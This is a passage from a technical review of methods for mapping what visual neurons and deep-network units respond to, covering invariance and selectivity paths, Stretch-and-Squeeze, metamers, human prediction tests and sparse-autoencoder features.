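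This score fell from V1 through V4 to IT (rank correlation with stage, −0.565). IT maps more often showed a single sharp peak, while V1 maps were more often broad or broken up. When Wang and Ponce made the same kind of maps for the robust ResNet-50, the score fell similarly with depth (−0.589, over about 9,500 units).

Differences in peak width alone can produce this trend, even if the number of peaks stays the same. Wang fitted bell-shaped functions to the maps. For a round peak, the response is proportional to exp(κ·cos δ), where δ is the angle from the peak on the hemisphere and κ measures sharpness. The average κ was 0.72 in V1, 1.82 in V4 and 3.19 in IT. If a map has a single round peak 20° from its centre, the loop around the peak opens where it meets the nearest edge, 70° from the peak. With the average κ of V1, this happens 39% of the way up from the lowest response to the highest,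 compared with 24% for V4 and 11% for IT. The score therefore falls from V1 to V4 to IT, matching the trend, even though each map has exactly one peak, so it is better evidence for sharper peaks than for a change in their number.

Noise can also break up contours, and the V1 recordings were the noisiest. But noise can't fully explain the trend, because the network units have no noise and show it too.

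The fitted functions also measure how elongated a peak is. For the average map, the response falls to a given level only about 1.3 times as far from the peak in the flattest direction as in the steepest. Wang concludes that the peaks are nearly round in the cortex too, but warns that a two-dimensional map can miss special directions. This limitation is serious because a map through two arbitrary directions is much like a pair of random walks, which can miss even a complete invariance. The directions on the maps came from the search, but the maps looked similar in the sessions where Wang also tried two random directions.

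In a later experiment that probed more directions, Wang and Ponce (2026) searched with a second generator, BigGAN, which produces images that look like photographs of objects. They then moved away from the final image along 10 to 20 directions, matching the steps by LPIPS. After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 342 of 660 directions affected the response significantly. The neurons may ignore some of the other 48%, which would count against isotropy, or noise may have hidden small effects. Of the 342 response curves, 52% were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps, which rose or fell steadily. After weak searches, the shares were 25% and 36%. A ramp may therefore only mean that the search stopped before reaching the peak, so an experimenter can't judge a peak's shape without first reaching it.

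The choice of generator also affects whether a search succeeds. In V1, all ten searches with DeePSim raised the firing rate, but none with BigGAN did. In posterior IT, the two generators did about equally well, with 67 and 65 successes out of 106. The same neuron in this area often led to two very different pictures. One site fired equally strongly for a brown curved surface from DeePSim and for a bird on grass from BigGAN. Wang and Ponce attribute this to a shared local feature, a curved edge that also appears in the bird's neck. Data from across the sites also support this explanation, but pictures from one site were only slightly more similar to each other than pictures from different sites (0.414 against 0.397 on a scale of network similarity).

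A shared feature would also affect whether the peaks are separate. Two images can be far apart in LPIPS because they mostly differ, even though they share the part that drives the unit. Gradually changing the rest might then connect them without lowering the response.

### A level set that follows the colours

For one neuron in posterior IT, the search found a round, reddish-pink object. Wang and Ponce looked at the contour where the response was 80% of its maximum. Along this loop, the object stayed roughly round while its colour went through the whole circle of hues. Photographs that drove the neuron in the same session included an orange, a green apple and brown toast, though they drove it less strongly than the best generated image. These photographs don't come from the loop, so they are separate evidence that makes it likely the neuron tolerates changes in colour.

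The transformation here, unusually, has a name. The loop alone would be weaker evidence because, as Wang and Ponce point out, it is easy to construct a transformation that a neuron ignores.

Along most of the level sets examined, several aspects of the image changed together in ways that a short phrase can't describe, in V1 and V4 as well as in IT. The proposed explanation is that when a neuron is tuned to several features, an image can lose some of one and gain some of another without changing the neuron's response. The transformations people have words for, such as rotation, may be only a small fraction of those that leave a neuron's response unchanged, as in Berkes and Wiskott's quadratic units.

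### Why the studies disagree about depth

Tsai and Cox found that a second level makes a unit's landscape more uneven, so that the response falls steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Wang and Ponce found that landscapes become more even towards the end of a deep network. Both findings can be true because they cover different ranges of depth. A second level lets a network subtract patterns, which creates steep directions. Over dozens of later layers, a unit may come to depend on so many features that there are few directions left in which its response hardly falls. The large ratios in the middle of ResNet-50 fit this account.

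Wang's reduced searches give some support to the idea that neurons in later visual areas need more features at once. With only 50 random dimensions of the code, V1 sites still reached about the same response as with all 4,096, while V4 sites reached 84% of the full search's gain and IT sites 71%. The reduced search also fell further short for a simulated neuron when Wang increased the number of dimensions it was tuned to. If a neuron needs many features at once, there are fewer directions in which the image can change without affecting its response.

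But the studies also differ in ways that could produce the disagreement without any real effect of depth:

| | Tsai and Cox | Wang and Ponce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters | random | trained, for robustness |
| Depth | one or two levels | fifty layers |
| Distance | angle between pixel vectors | LPIPS |
| Images allowed | any pattern of fixed energy | those the generator can produce |

Robust training could flatten the steepest directions. It is meant to stop small perturbations from changing the network's output. If it also makes units inside the network less sensitive to these perturbations, the nearest image with a reduced response moves farther away and the ratio shrinks. The peaks in an ordinary ResNet-50 might be much less even. There is also no reason to expect random filters to make a unit equally sensitive to all changes that people notice.

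The choice of distance measure mainly affects how invariant a unit appears. Shifting the stripes may move the image 90° away in pixel space but only a short distance in LPIPS, so a tolerance that is enormous by Tsai and Cox's measure can be modest by Wang and Ponce's. The generator could affect estimates of both selectivity and invariance, since it may be unable to produce the pattern that most suppresses a unit or the odd-looking image that least changes the unit's response.

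The most useful comparison would change one of these factors at a time for the same units. A researcher could repeat the searches for the nearest and farthest images on late units of the robust ResNet-50, still using the generator but replacing LPIPS with the pixel angle. If the ratio rose from 1.77 to the values of the middle layers, the choice of distance measure would explain most of the disagreement. Searching over pixels directly, with LPIPS as the distance, would isolate the effect of the generator. Running the same searches on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on a copy with random weights would separate the effect of robustness from that of training in general. If the late units stayed more isotropic than the middle ones in all these versions, depth would be the best explanation.

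## Stretch-and-Squeeze: distance measured inside the network

Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method by Tausani and colleagues, lets researchers choose whether to measure the change to an image in the pixels, a middle layer or a late layer of the network. Tausani and colleagues measured distance at several of these stages for the same units, which separates the effect of the distance measure from differences between networks.

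### What pixel distance rewards

The Gabor patch on the complex unit's ring that is farthest from g₀ in pixels is −g₀, the same patch with light and dark swapped. Similarly, the image farthest in pixels from a photograph is black wherever the photograph is brighter than mid-grey and white wherever it is darker. A search for the largest pixel distance therefore tends to swap light and dark, which reveals little about the shapes or objects that a unit tolerates.

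Changing how distance is measured changes which image the search returns, but not which images the unit tolerates. Take the earlier unit with three equal filters, a, b and c, and let a be the reference image. Suppose an earlier layer contains the outputs of the same three filters, but with the output of c tripled. In pixels, the farthest image of length 1 that keeps the full response is −a, at a distance of 2. In the earlier layer, −a is still at a distance of 2, but c is at √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, and the farthest such image lies close to c.

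### The two objectives

Stretch-and-Squeeze starts from a reference image x̃. This is usually the unit's optimal stimulus, which Tausani and colleagues find with 500 rounds of XDREAM, but it can also be a photograph. Let a(x) now stand for the list of all activations at the chosen stage when the network receives image x. At the pixel stage, a(x) is the image itself. To look for invariance, the search minimises two quantities at once:

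−‖a(x) − a(x̃)‖ and |f(x) − f(x̃)|.

Minimising the first makes the change at the chosen stage as large as possible, which is the stretch. Minimising the second keeps the unit's response close to its response to the reference, which is the squeeze. To look for a small change that breaks the response, the search reverses both signs:

‖a(x) − a(x̃)‖ and −|f(x) − f(x̃)|.

As written, the last term rewards a rise in the response as much as a fall. This hardly matters if x̃ is the optimal stimulus, but if x̃ is a photograph, the search could also succeed by increasing the unit's response.

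No single image is likely to be best on both quantities. Cadena and colleagues handled a similar conflict with a weight, λ. Tausani and colleagues instead sort the images into Pareto fronts. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on both quantities and better on one. For example, in a search for invariance, image A might be at a distance of 200 from the reference and differ from it in response by 5, while the figures are 250 and 8 for image B and 190 and 6 for image C. A dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so A and B form the first front and C the second. Within each front, invariance searches put the image with the closest response first, which gives the order A, B, C. Response-breaking searches order each front at random, so that they don't settle too early on one kind of change.

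CMA-ES uses this ranking to search over the codes of DeePSim, the generator from the previous section. Each round produces 50 images, and CMA-ES uses the best 30% to choose the codes for the next 50. Tausani and colleagues chose this generator because newer ones add photorealistic detail that early and middle units probably don't encode. Invariance searches start from random codes, and response-breaking searches start from the reference.

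A run lasts at most 500 rounds, or 25,000 images. It can stop earlier, at thresholds set by the unit's responses to the roughly 1.2 million training photographs of ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image classifiers. An invariance search stops when at least 90% of its current images drive the unit as strongly as the photograph that drives it most. A response-breaking search stops when at least 90% of its current images drive the unit no more than the photograph that drives it least. Tausani and colleagues then compute one front from all the images of the run and analyse only the last image on it.

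The front of an invariance search resembles an invariance curve, since it shows how well the response can be preserved at each distance. The front of a response-breaking search likewise resembles a selectivity curve. Tausani and colleagues plot a few such fronts, but most of their results use a single point from each. Using fronts still requires the choice that λ makes explicit. Putting the closest response first favours the squeeze over the stretch, and because the stopping rule depends only on the response, a run can end while the distance is still growing.

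Tausani and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their method is the first gradient-free way to map the invariances of visual units systematically. But Tsai and Cox, whom they don't cite, searched for invariance paths with CMA-ES ten years earlier. The new parts are the generator, which makes the search practical for deep units, and the choice of stage.

### Results with distance in pixels

The first experiment used 77 readout units of a robust ResNet-50. These units are in the last layer, and each one represents a category, such as "cup". Tausani and colleagues ran both kinds of search ten times per unit. On average, the invariant images were 271 from the optimal stimulus and lost 34% of its response. The response-breaking images were only 72 away and lost 111%. (A loss of more than 100% means that the response became negative, which is possible for a readout unit.)

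The images are 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values between 0 and 1 per pixel, so a black image and a white one are √(3 × 224²) = 388 apart. A distance of 271 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.70 per colour value. A value near mid-grey can't change by much more than 0.5, so much of the image must have switched between light and dark. This fits the pictures, in which luminance and contrast changed most. Tsai and Cox excluded such changes by fixing the energy and stopping at 90°, but Stretch-and-Squeeze does neither.

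The invariant images are still very effective stimuli, despite a 34% loss in response. That loss is larger than those accepted by Cadena and colleagues, who kept 90% of the maximum response, and Ding and colleagues, who kept 85%. But it is measured against the optimal stimulus, which drives these units harder than photographs do. About 63% of the invariance runs reached the 500-round limit without meeting the stopping rule, and even the images from these runs produced on average 85% of the response to the best photograph.

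For comparison, Tausani and colleagues rotated, shifted and rescaled the optimal stimulus. Even the most extreme of these transformations changed the pixels less than Stretch-and-Squeeze did, yet lowered the response much more. This is good evidence that the units tolerate changes that tests with chosen transformations miss. It is weaker evidence that the units tolerate more change overall, because the comparison measures change by the same distance that Stretch-and-Squeeze maximises, and rotating an image doesn't turn its dark parts light. Changes in brightness and contrast would have been a stronger baseline.

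They also repeated the search with each half of the objective alone and found that both halves are necessary. Matching only the response produced effective images, but these were no farther from the reference than the random starting images. Maximising only pixel distance left the response near its starting level.

### Adversarial examples and selectivity paths

An adversarial example is an image with a small, targeted change that alters a network's output. Researchers mostly use these images to test a network's robustness, but *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) notes that they can also help explore the geometry of what the network has learned.

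A selectivity path is closely related to an adversarial attack. The search for a path fixes the distance from an image and finds the lowest response, while an attack can find the smallest change that produces a given result. If the lowest response falls steadily as distance grows, both searches find the same images, provided they use the same unit, starting image and measure of distance.

A selectivity path starts from the unit's optimal stimulus, whereas an adversarial attack typically starts from an ordinary photograph that the network classifies correctly. An attack also targets the network's classification, which depends on several units. Suppose the cup unit gives 10 for a photograph of a cup and the candle unit gives 7. If a small change lowers the first to 8 and raises the second to 9, the network classifies the photograph as a candle, although the cup unit has kept 80% of its response.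 Selectivity paths and invariant images for the cup unit don't depend on the candle unit's response, so the network wouldn't necessarily classify an invariant image for the cup unit as a cup.

The two also differ in scale. The robust ResNet-50 was trained against perturbations of length 3. If the colour values of a photograph typically differ from mid-grey by a quarter of the range, such a perturbation turns the image by less than 2°. Tsai and Cox's first measurement is at 18°, so their curves can't show whether the response collapses within the first few degrees.

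The response-breaking images of Stretch-and-Squeeze have more in common with a selectivity path than with a typical adversarial example. They start from the optimal stimulus, and their average distance of 72 from it is 24 times the length of the perturbations used in training. The changes are visible and meaningful, not noise. Tausani and colleagues attribute the large distance to the network's robustness and to their strict goal of silencing the unit, whereas an ordinary attack only has to change the network's answer. The generator probably contributes too, because it is poorly suited to producing the faint, noisy patterns that work against standard networks. A smaller change might therefore silence the same units if the search could alter every pixel freely.

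### Stretching at three depths

Tausani and colleagues then ran the invariance search for the same 77 readout units, measuring the distance at three stages: in the pixels, in a middle layer with 200,704 activations and in a late layer with 25,088. They did this for both the robust ResNet-50 and a standard one.

Stretching the pixels mainly changed luminance and contrast, and sometimes the size of the object. Stretching the middle layer changed texture and colour, while stretching the late layer changed the viewpoint or produced several copies of the object. Tausani and colleagues stress that these labels are approximate and that most of the changes are too complex to put into words.

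To check that the three groups of images differ, they trained a classifier to tell from an image's pixels which stage the search had stretched. Using a few tens of principal components, it was almost always right for the standard network and right more than 80% of the time for the robust one, where chance was 33%. This shows that the stage affects the images, but it doesn't test whether "texture" and "viewpoint" are the right names for the differences.

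The amount of variation between repeated runs for the same unit also differed. The table gives the average distance between their results at the stretched stage, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between two photographs of the same category.

| Stretched stage | Standard network | Robust network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| Middle layer | 1.24 | 1.66 |
| Late layer | 0.85 | 1.27 |

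The low variety in pixels would make sense if these searches all move towards a kind of negative of their reference, because each reference has only one negative.

For the robust network's chickadee unit, Tausani and colleagues collected 500 invariant images per stage and estimated how many dimensions each collection has. A method based on each image's two nearest neighbours gave estimates of 10 to 30. Principal component analysis needed 230 to 340 components to capture 95% of the variation, which suggests that the collections are strongly curved. By both methods, the middle layer's collection had the most dimensions and the pixel collection the fewest. These figures come from one unit and describe where the searches end, not the whole level set, which is normally far larger.

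The method also works on hidden units. For 50 units in each of the two layers, the search maximised the pixel distance and so changed most of what wasn't needed to activate the unit. The necessary pattern stood out because it remained in every image. Some of this change is easy to achieve, however, because the pixel distance also counts changes outside a unit's receptive field.

### What people and other networks recognise

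If a network's invariances are like those of human vision, people should still recognise the object in an invariant image. Tausani and colleagues tested this using reference photographs from 12 categories. Twenty-five people saw each image for a twentieth of a second, then a noise pattern, and chose one of the 12 categories. The test doesn't measure whether people can predict the unit's response.

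People recognised the robust network's images much more often overall. For that network, accuracy was highest when the search had stretched the pixels, lower for the middle layer and lowest for the late layer. For the standard network, the late-layer images were the easiest, with no significant difference between the other two. (One of the published test statistics has the opposite sign, but it contradicts the text and the other tests, so it is probably a slip.)

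Six network designs, each in a standard and a robust version, served as observers in the same test. The table gives their average accuracy. Guessing would give about 8%.

| Source of the images | Stretched stage | Standard observers | Robust observers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Pixels | 40% | 22% |
| | Middle layer | 48% | 26% |
| | Late layer | 78% | 64% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Pixels | 84% | 94% |
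| | Middle layer | 72% | 86% |
| | Late layer | 72% | 89% |

Robust observers recognised the robust network's late-layer images more often than the standard network's, at 89% compared with 64%. The advantage disappeared only for standard observers, so Tausani and colleagues' conclusion that this kind of robust training "fails to increase the interpretability of high-level invariances" is too strong. The gap between the two networks shrank with depth, but mostly because the standard network's images became easier to recognise. For robust observers, accuracy on those images rose by 41 percentage points from pixels to the late layer, while accuracy on the robust network's images fell by 5.

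The drop also depends on the type of robust training. The network in these tests was trained against perturbations of limited total length (L2). Tausani and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations that change no colour value by more than 4/255 (L∞). Observers with the same type of training recognised its images about equally well at every stage, or better at later stages.

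### Comparison with metamers

A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a reference image at one layer of a network. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues found that people and other networks couldn't recognise metamers made from the late layers of standard networks, but were much better at recognising those from robust networks.

Tausani and colleagues found the same pattern when they used Feather's gradient-based method to make metamers from their own reference photographs. Standard observers recognised 31% of the standard network's late-layer metamers, but 78% of its late-layer Stretch-and-Squeeze images. Tausani and colleagues think the results differ because a metamer stays as close as possible to the reference at the chosen layer, while a Stretch-and-Squeeze image moves as far away as it can.

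The two methods differ in other ways that could matter as much. A metamer must preserve the activations of a whole layer, while Stretch-and-Squeeze preserves the activation of only one readout unit. The metamer search can also alter pixels freely, whereas the generator keeps Stretch-and-Squeeze images fairly natural. Tausani and colleagues note that their images lack the fine patterns usually seen in the optimal stimuli of standard networks, and suggest that the generator is responsible. The generator may also make the late-layer images easier to recognise. A metamer search over the generator's codes would help separate these explanations.

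The standard network's late-layer metamers also match their references poorly. Their average distance from the reference in that layer was 357, while two photographs of the same category were 385 apart. In the robust network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. So the low accuracy for the standard network may be partly because the search failed to produce true metamers.

### How much the chosen stage determines

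Tausani and colleagues agree that the stage affects which invariances the search finds, and treat this as a finding. They argue that a readout unit becomes insensitive to increasingly complex properties: first luminance, then texture, then pose. Stretching at different depths would reveal these steps one at a time.

The images are sound evidence whatever the stage, since each one drives the unit strongly. But if a kind of change is missing from the results for one stage, the unit may still be invariant to it.

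The hierarchical interpretation needs more support. Even for a unit that gave the same response to every image, stretching the pixels would change luminance, and stretching a late layer would change whatever that layer represents, perhaps pose. The difference between the stages would then come entirely from the distance measure. A useful control would be to stretch the middle and late layers without preserving any response and see whether the same kinds of change appear. Tausani and colleagues ran this control only in pixels.

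The amount of searching also differed between stages. In the robust network, 63% of the pixel runs used all 500 rounds, compared with 36% for the middle layer and 21% for the late one. The other runs stopped once the response was high enough. Tausani and colleagues show that the distance had levelled off in the pixel runs, but the late-layer runs might have reached a greater distance if they had continued longer.

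Two vision transformers, networks that combine information from across the whole image in every layer, gave a different result from ResNet-50. As with ResNet-50, stretching their pixels produced images that other networks recognised poorly, but the images for the middle and late layers looked alike and were about equally recognisable. Tausani and colleagues relate this to transformers' less strictly hierarchical processing. The steps from texture to pose therefore do not occur in all image classifiers.

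### Use on living neurons

Stretch-and-Squeeze has apparently not yet been used on living neurons. Tausani and colleagues call such use the next step. Their laboratory's research summary, SISSA's *Computation*, says the method is for both networks and visual cortex, but the only related work it lists is the conference paper, which contains no neural recordings.

Measuring distance in pixels would require recording only the target neuron, but measuring it inside the brain would also require recording from an earlier stage, where electrodes reach only a small fraction of the neurons. To simulate this, Tausani and colleagues measured the distance with only 1,000 or 100 randomly chosen units of a layer. The invariant images were similar to those from the full layer, even though 100 units are 0.05% of the middle layer. The researchers suggest that this works because many units carry overlapping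 information. It also helps that the squared distance is a sum over units, so a random sample estimates it up to a constant factor, which is enough for the ranking.

Real recordings would be harder because the neurons near an electrode are not a random sample and their responses are noisy. A full run takes about two minutes on a computer, but in an experiment, showing 25,000 images for a fifth of a second each would take 83 minutes, without repeats and for just one invariant image. Tausani and colleagues suggest running searches in parallel for neurons that see different parts of the image, or searching for the shared invariances of a group of neurons with similar preferences.

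Fitting a network to the neurons first, as Ding and colleagues did in mice, takes far fewer presentations, but the images are only as good as the fitted network. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses networks fitted to macaque V1 and V4 neurons to find the images that excite each neuron least. It concentrates on neurons that respond in a graded way to most images, because their weak responses are the most informative. The search starts from noise and doesn't have to stay near the preferred image, so it shows what suppresses a neuron but not the smallest change to the preferred image that would suppress it.

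## Whether the images let people predict a unit's response

If a set of images shows what a unit responds to, someone who has studied them should be able to predict the unit's response to new images. Tausani and colleagues only asked people to name the object in an image. Other researchers have tested prediction directly, but they used images from the extremes of a unit's response range rather than paths.

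### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested units of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier. Each unit was a whole channel, and its response was the average over all positions in the image. In the standard version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that produced a very high response and nine that produced a very low one. They had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's response range, produced the high response. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made by gradient ascent.

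Ten people who knew convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 units.

| Reference images | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs, nine high and nine low | 92% | 91% |
| Synthetic, nine high and nine low | 82% | 72% |
| Photograph, one high | not tested | 73% |
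| Synthetic, one high | not tested | 64% |
| None | close to 50% | not tested |

The synthetic images help, but ordinary photographs help more. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and units that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were at most slightly easier to predict than random ones.

The photographs have an advantage because the new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. The synthetic images are also atypical, as the optimal stimulus of a quadratic unit can be. They drove the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Stopping the gradient ascent when the synthetic images drove the units as strongly as the photographs didn't help, because the resulting images showed hardly any meaningful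 features.

### Larger and newer models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave crowd workers the same task for 767 units from nine models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

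With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. No model was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Robust training made the synthetic images for ResNet-50 more helpful, but photographs were still far better.

The 80% is for the easiest version of the task, in which both new photographs come from the ends of the unit's range. For two models, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile, with the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with synthetic images. A photograph at the 99th percentile still drives the unit harder than 99 in 100 others, so people who had seen the extremes knew little about the responses just below them. Paths might help, because they show how the response falls.

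In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that compares images by perceptual similarity. For single units, its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human scores allows. They also used the program to choose units that should be especially easy or hard for people, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed this.

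The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, and GoogLeNet scored highest. This larger sample suggests that scores fall as models classify ImageNet photographs more accurately (r about −0.5), whereas the human study had found no clear trend for photographs. However, accuracy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models, and many of the models are closely related.

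### What low-response images add

In the second experiment, participants did better when they saw low-response images as well as high ones. The program's decision rule shows how this can happen. Let H and L be the high and low reference images, q₊ and q₋ the two new photographs, and s the average similarity of a photograph to a set. The program is more likely than not to choose correctly if

[s(q₊, H) − s(q₊, L)] − [s(q₋, H) − s(q₋, L)] > 0.

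Suppose that both photographs have a similarity of 0.5 to the high images, but q₊ has a similarity of 0.3 to the low images and q₋ has one of 0.6. The high images alone don't distinguish the two photographs. With the low images included, the total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which favours the right answer.

Some of this gain has little to do with understanding the unit. A few participants told Borowski and colleagues that if they recognised the low-response photograph, they picked the other one. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) argues that this shortcut gives each model a different chance level, which makes comparisons between models unfair. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes a task that tests low-response images separately. Participants match one cluster of 24 images to another, and in half of the trials the target cluster contains low-response images.

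Low-response images can also correct a wrong idea about the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a unit for feathers would have photographs of birds among its highest-response images, so a person couldn't tell whether it responds to feathers, beaks or the greenery behind them. A low-response photograph of greenery without a bird would rule out the greenery. But the photographs with the lowest responses in a dataset usually differ from those with the highest in almost every way, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of what the unit responds to.

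A selectivity path should give a finer comparison, because it stays as close as possible to the optimal stimulus while the response falls. If only the texture of the feathers disappears along the path, the texture must matter. Seeing this would keep a person from choosing a photograph for an irrelevant similarity. An invariance path would keep them from rejecting one for a difference that doesn't affect the unit's response. The two paths therefore give the viewer more than images with high and low responses do, because they also show which changes matter.

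### How to test the paths

None of these experiments showed people an invariance path or a selectivity path. The closest is an occlusion task that Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They started from a photograph that drives a GoogLeNet unit strongly and covered part of it with a plain square, 90 pixels wide. They kept the positions that left the response highest and lowest, and asked people which of the two images had the higher response. This is like comparing one image from each path, except that the photograph can only be changed by adding a square.

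People were right 60% of the time without reference images and 67% with synthetic ones (the abstract gives 68%). Photographs and other kinds of reference image gave 66% to 67% accuracy. Most of what people could predict therefore came from looking at the photograph they were judging, and reference images of the unit's peak added little. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that, on the same kind of task with a newer visualisation method, the units of a vision transformer were significantly harder to predict than those of ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

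A test of the paths could show every participant the optimal stimulus. For each unit, five groups would also see ten more images with their measured responses:

- ten from two invariance paths;
- ten from two selectivity paths;
- five from each kind of path;
- ten from random walks;
- ten photographs, half with high and half with low responses.

A sixth group would see only the optimal stimulus. The first five groups need to see the same number of images, because having more reference images helps whatever they show. Photographs are a necessary control because someone can alter a network so that its synthesised images mislead people about its units.

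People would judge which of two new photographs gives the higher response. Both responses should be well below the maximum, and both photographs should be equally far from the optimal stimulus in LPIPS, so that people can't answer by ruling one out or by comparing overall resemblance to that stimulus. People could also rate photographs one at a time, which would avoid a forced choice.

Such a test is affordable. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) calculated that detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes about 84 units with 30 answers each. At 40 answers per person, six groups would need 378 people. At the $2.79 per person they paid, this comes to about $1,050, plus the cost of replacing people who fail the checks.

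If the random-walk group did as well as the group with both paths, extra images would help but the searches would add nothing. If the group with photographs did best, as the earlier results suggest it would, the paths could still be a good way to measure units, though not to explain them to people. Paths from an image generator are probably more likely to help people predict responses than pixel paths, which may look like noise for deep units.

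### Units that respond to unrelated things

All of these tests assume that a single unit is the right thing to explain. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, illustrate the problem with this assumption using the example of a neuron that responds to both cars and cats. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units, so several features have to share a unit.

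Let a be an image of a car and b an image of a cat, both of length 1 and orthogonal to each other, and let a unit compute

f(x) = max(0, a·x, 0.9 b·x).

The optimal stimulus is the car, with a response of 1, and the cat is a second peak, with a response of 0.9. Along the great circle from the car to the cat, the response drops to 0.67 at 48° from the car and then rises again. Images with a response of 0.8 form two separate pieces, one 37° from the car and the other 27° from the cat, and nothing near either peak suggests that the other exists.

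A perfect search for the invariance path would find responses of 0.95, 0.81, 0.73, 0.86 and 0.90 at the five angles that Tsai and Cox use. The dip in the middle indicates a second peak. In practice, the search would probably miss most of this pattern. At 54°, what is left of the car gives 0.59 in every direction, and the cat raises the response only if it makes up at least 0.81 of the direction w. The cat typically makes up about 0.09 of a random direction in a patch of 121 pixels, so nearly all candidates give the same response and CMA-ES has no slope to follow.

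At 90° the car is gone, and even a trace of the cat raises the response, so the measured curve would probably follow the cosine baseline down to 0.31 at 72° and then jump to 0.90 at 90°. The jump and the sudden change of picture show that the search has landed on another peak, even though a high response at 90° usually suggests invariance.

A unit can have two peaks without being polysemantic, because the front and side views of one object could produce both. So even if Wang and Ponce are right that late units have separate peaks, those units may not respond to unrelated things. A polysemantic unit can also have a single peak. Suppose a unit computes max(0, a·x + b·x), where a and b are orthogonal unit vectors representing car and cat. Among stimuli of unit length, its optimum is an equal blend of the two, which gives a response of 1.41, compared with 1 for either alone.

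The distribution of a unit's responses also can't establish whether less extreme photographs reflect the same behaviour as the reference images, because it shows how many photographs produce each response but not which ones. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distributions for 15 GoogLeNet units had a single peak, and argued that the less extreme photographs in their harder task therefore probably reflect the same behaviour. But the distribution for the car-and-cat unit could have a single peak even if all nine reference photographs showed cars and the photograph at the 95th percentile showed a cat.

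### Looking for better directions

If features share units, a weighted combination of units may be easier to understand than any one of them. Such a combination is called a direction. For a layer with responses f₁(x), …, f_N(x), the response along a direction u is

f_u(x) = u₁f₁(x) + … + u_N f_N(x).

A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns many directions at once. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a list of numbers, usually longer than the list of activations, and its decoder reconstructs the activations from those numbers. Training keeps nearly all the numbers at zero for any one input, which makes each number, or feature, more likely to represent something specific. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to a vision transformer's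 activations for small image patches.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines CLIP, a network that relates images to text. By the paper's own score, the autoencoder's features are much less polysemantic than the original neurons, one of which might respond to both cellphones and rulers. Changing one feature in the vision network can also insert or suppress a concept in the output of an attached language model. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses such interventions to label features. The experimenter gives the vision network a blank white image and turns up one feature, and the language model describes the result. This avoids guessing a feature's meaning from the photographs that activate it strongly, which may share irrelevant properties.

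There is less evidence that people find these features easier to predict. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a user study in which 21 initial participants saw five high-response images for each of two features and named what the features had in common. They then predicted scores for 16 patches in each of ten new images. This test is more demanding than a forced choice, but the researchers chose the two features, bare branches and bodies of water, and these may be unusually clear.

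Comparisons between a layer's original units and other features or directions have given mixed results. In an initial exploratory analysis, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between the original units and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, Klindt and colleagues used K-means to group similar activations and took the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher than both single neurons and a sparse autoencoder.

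Klindt and colleagues score a direction by the average similarity of its five highest-response images, which may favour K-means because K-means groups similar images. The score also penalises invariance. A unit that responds to a dog from every side has more varied highest-response images than one that responds only to dogs' faces, even though both respond to one kind of thing. The program that scores 835 models also relies on similarity, so it may have the same bias.

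The case against single units is incomplete. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) notes that some kinds of tuning, such as those of complex cells in V1 and cells that prefer faces, recur across individuals and species. This suggests that some prominent features have dedicated neurons.

### Paths along a direction

The path method also works for a direction, with the same search for the optimal stimulus, fixed angles and cosine baseline, because f_u(x) is still one number for each image. In an artificial network, this takes negligible extra computation. In the brain, an experimenter would have to record simultaneously from every neuron that has a weight in u.

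Low selectivity curves could come from the choice of direction rather than from the units, because the proof that a simplified one-level unit can't fall below the cosine baseline doesn't cover directions with negative weights. For a sparse autoencoder feature, the search works better on the weighted sum before the threshold than on the final value. The final value is zero for most images, which leaves the search without a slope to follow, and the threshold makes the curves steeper.

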